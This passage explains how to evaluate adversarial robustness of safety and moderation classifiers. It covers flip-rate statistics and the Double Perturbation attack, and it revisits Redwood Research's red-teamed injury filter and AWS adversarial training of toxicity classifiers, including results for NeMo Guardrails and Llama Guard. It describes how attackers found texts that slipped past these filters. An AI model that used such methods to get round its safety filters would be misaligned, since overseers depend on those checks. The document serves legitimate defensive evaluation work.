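|---|---|---|---|---|
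| Never in the same triple | 15 | 20 | 0 | 65 |
| Independently | 12 | 17 | 3 | 68 |
| Together as often as possible | 0 | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The developer has to count the triples and report the joint figure, because nobody can calculate it from the 85% and the 80%. The joint figure is harder to inflate than either score alone. A classifier that flags everything gets 100% on the originals and the paraphrases but doesn't get any triple entirely right. Contrast sets use a joint score for the same reason.

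The overlap can also suggest whether the two errors share a cause. If both errors keep occurring in the same triples, the classifier may depend on a single phrase in each text.

### Any flip in a set

Some tests, like the one that measured label flip rates for guard models, count a whole set of paraphrases as flipped if any of them changes the verdict. Suppose each paraphrase has a 2% chance of doing so. With 16 paraphrases and independent chances, the probability of at least one flip is

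1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

One tester could report a flip rate of 2% per paraphrase and another a rate of 28% per set of paraphrases for the same classifier. The 28% assumes that flips are independent, which real flips are not. The rate per set would be 2% if the same texts flipped under every paraphrase, and 32% if no text flipped under more than one. A reader who doesn't know how many paraphrases the testers used can't compare a rate per set with other rates.

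If the testers chose the paraphrases at random, either rate is weak evidence about what a search would find. A failed search is also limited evidence of robustness, since a different program or a person with more time may succeed.

### Stable texts with unstable neighbours

Most tests start from a fixed collection of texts. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a classifier that is stable on those texts is also stable on similar ones.

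Their method changes a text twice. It first replaces a few words to produce a natural sentence nearby, which is allowed to have a different meaning. It then replaces one word of the new sentence with a synonym. If x̃ is the nearby sentence and x̃ ⊕ p is the same sentence after the synonym replacement p, the method succeeds when

f(x̃ ⊕ p) ≠ f(x̃)

This comparison doesn't include the original text, so only the second change has to preserve the true label.

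One film review said that a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". The method replaced "grease" with "musicals", and the classifier still called the review negative. It then replaced "bad" with "unhealthy", and the classifier called it positive. (The second replacement also shows how odd a synonym list can be.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the double method on film review classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand synonym replacements. One was a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer. Its training makes it possible to prove that no combination of listed synonyms changes the verdict on a given test text, but the proof doesn't cover the text's neighbours. Two ordinary attacks on this network succeeded on 23.0% and 64.4% of the test texts, while the double method found an unstable neighbour for 96.0% of them, after changing 1.3 words on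 average.

Some of these flips were probably correct. People labelled 100 of the successful cases before and after the synonym replacement, and their label stayed the same for only 71% of the neighbours, compared with 85% for the original texts. If the 71% holds for this network, about 68% of the test texts have a neighbour with a false flip, which is still far more than 23.0%.

Unstable neighbours may be rare despite the 96.0%. The method considers up to 20 replacements for each word, so a 20-word sentence can have 400 neighbours that differ by one word. If 1% of them were unstable, independently of one another, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. Someone trying to get past a classifier needs only one such text, but the effect on people who write ordinary messages depends on how often they would produce one by accident.

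Testing neighbours can also correct a result based on too few texts. In another part of the study, "actress" could replace "actor" in only two test sentences. On average, the replacement made a sentiment classifier's predictions more negative on these two sentences but more positive on 141,780 sentences near them.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes how the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a classifier that almost never fails, even under attack. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated the next one. The classifier then rejected any continuation it classified as describing an injury to a character. The researchers chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes that a more powerful AI system might cause, where even one failure would be unacceptable.

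The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts of fan fiction. Then they hired people to write texts describing injuries that the classifier would pass, and trained it on those. These attackers could write anything, so the test was much broader than one limited to small edits. To get more attack texts, the researchers had GPT-3, a language model, paraphrase the successful ones. Finally, they gave the attackers a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

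| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious texts missed, out of 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless texts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a person to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the time that an attacker needed but had no measurable effect on the classifier's performance on the random sample. The classifier was already very reliable there because it rejected any continuation with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%, a threshold so low that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. The sample was also too small to reveal a moderate improvement, since the classifier missed only two cases with adversarial training and two without it.

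So many false alarms are acceptable in a story generator because it can write another continuation. People liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. But a moderation service with the same threshold might block a quarter of its users' harmless messages. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the project's leader explained that the team needed a measure of quality because otherwise a classifier could always answer "unsafe".

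The final classifier looks much more reliable when tested on a random sample than when someone searches for failures. It let through about one in 1,200 of the injurious texts in the random sample, but a person with the right tool could find a failure in less than half an hour.

#### How the researchers later saw the result

The team soon decided that its first announcement had been too positive and said it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the original hopes.

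Follow-up tests supported the more modest view. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted attack texts held back from training, although people had labelled most of them injurious. So it hadn't learned to recognise the injuries in these texts, and relied on the very low threshold to catch any of them. One researcher also took about 40 minutes to produce a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, below even that threshold.

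The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to spot signs of its attackers' methods. Many attackers had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the classifier only once while the attackers were using the tool. Most of the attackers' texts were also borderline, so training included few blatant failures like the exploding eyes. The team thought that more frequent retraining and rewards for finding blatant failures would have helped.

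Redwood's researchers next turned to simpler tasks in which a program could check for failures, and Redwood later moved on to other research. Developers of guard models have continued to train on attack texts, in HaloGuard's case on a much larger scale. The failures of Redwood's classifier are weak evidence about current guard models, because it had only 304 million parameters and the researchers expected larger models to do substantially better.

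### Checking a company's claim

The 2026 report on HaloGuard gives error rates on separate benchmarks but doesn't group each prompt with its edited versions, so readers can't use it to answer most of the questions. Zhu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services gave more of the necessary detail in 2024, when they reported that adversarial training had cut the attack success rate on a toxicity classifier from 75% to under 15%.

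| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which edits? | Misspellings and word replacements from 25 attack methods |
| Who checked the label? | Two language models filtered the texts, and people judged 94.2% of a sample to be toxic |
| Sampled or searched? | Searched, but against three stand-in classifiers, not the retrained one |
| Which texts? | All edited toxic texts in the test set, even if the classifier would have missed the original |
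| Any label-changing edits? | No |

The label check was fairly careful. If the sample is representative, 5.8% of the edited texts were harmless, so the classifier may have been right about some of the remaining "successes".

The search is the weakest part because the edited texts did not change after the retraining. The result therefore doesn't show how long a new search against the retrained classifier would take to succeed. Redwood's attackers, by contrast, worked directly against the final classifier.

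The researchers also tested harmless texts that a search had edited to look toxic, and these results change how to read the headline figure. The table covers two classifiers, DistilBERT and detoxify, and the headline figure is for DistilBERT.

| Edited texts added to training | DistilBERT: toxic missed | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | Detoxify: toxic missed | Detoxify: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
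| None | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Toxic only | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Balanced toxic and harmless | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training on toxic edits alone made both classifiers more likely to flag any edited text, toxic or harmless. DistilBERT missed far fewer toxic texts but flagged three quarters of the harmless ones. With a balanced mixture, both classifiers kept most of the improvement and avoided most of the extra false alarms. DistilBERT still flagged over half of the harmless texts, but these came from a search for difficult cases. Its results on ordinary comments barely changed.

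The detoxify figures for harmless texts need some caution. The paper says they come from a set of 1,575 texts, but the percentages it gives, 23.02% and 3.97%, aren't possible with a set of that size. They match 29 and 5 texts out of 126, the size of a second test set made from Twitter posts. If so, the increase in false alarms is real but rests on few texts.

Zhu and colleagues also tried their edited comments on existing moderation systems. NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 8.9% of the toxic texts derived from Wikipedia comments but flagged 60.3% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard missed 77.2% of the toxic texts and flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones. A test with only toxic texts would make NeMo Guardrails look far more robust than Llama Guard. Part of Llama Guard's high miss rate may also come from a different policy on plain insults.

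None of these tests measures missed changes, because every edit was supposed to preserve the label. The researchers could have measured them by keeping the sentence about "capable geeks" and others like it, which their filter discarded, and checking whether the retrained classifiers still called those sentences benign.

### When people disagree about the label

If careful judges disagree about a text's label, it isn't clear whether an edit has preserved or reversed the true label, so neither oversmoothing nor adversarial fragility is well defined for that text.

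People often disagree about how to label edited texts. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had five people label texts produced by attacks on several language tasks. Only around 10% of the texts received at least four votes for the original label. The other 90% include both texts whose meaning had changed and texts that people couldn't agree on, so the figure doesn't show how common each problem was.

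Disagreement can look like a label change even when nobody has edited the text. Suppose 60% of qualified judges would call a text harmful. A random panel of five then has a majority for "harmful" about 68% of the time, so two separate panels give the text different labels about

2 × 0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 43%

of the time. If 90% of judges would call the text harmful, two panels disagree less than 2% of the time. A tester who has one panel label the originals and another label the edited versions will therefore record many false "label changes" among disputed texts.

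Redwood's researchers let labelers answer "Unsure" and treated those texts as injurious during training. This gave the classifier a clear rule, although a different rule would have changed which verdicts counted as errors. For the random test sample, labelers had to choose one of the two labels because a misunderstanding with the labeling company had removed the "Unsure" option. The classifier had only two misses, so one doubtful label could have halved the measured failure rate or raised it by half.

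Many testers discard disputed texts, as HateCheck did. This makes the test easier, because disputed texts are often close to the true boundary, where a small edit is most likely to matter.

Another option is to keep the disputed texts and report the share of judges who called each version harmful. Suppose an edit lowers that share from 60% to 40%, while the classifier's score stays at 0.6. Under majority vote, this counts as a missed change, just as a drop from 100% to 0% would. Reporting the shares distinguishes the 20-point drop from the 100-point one.
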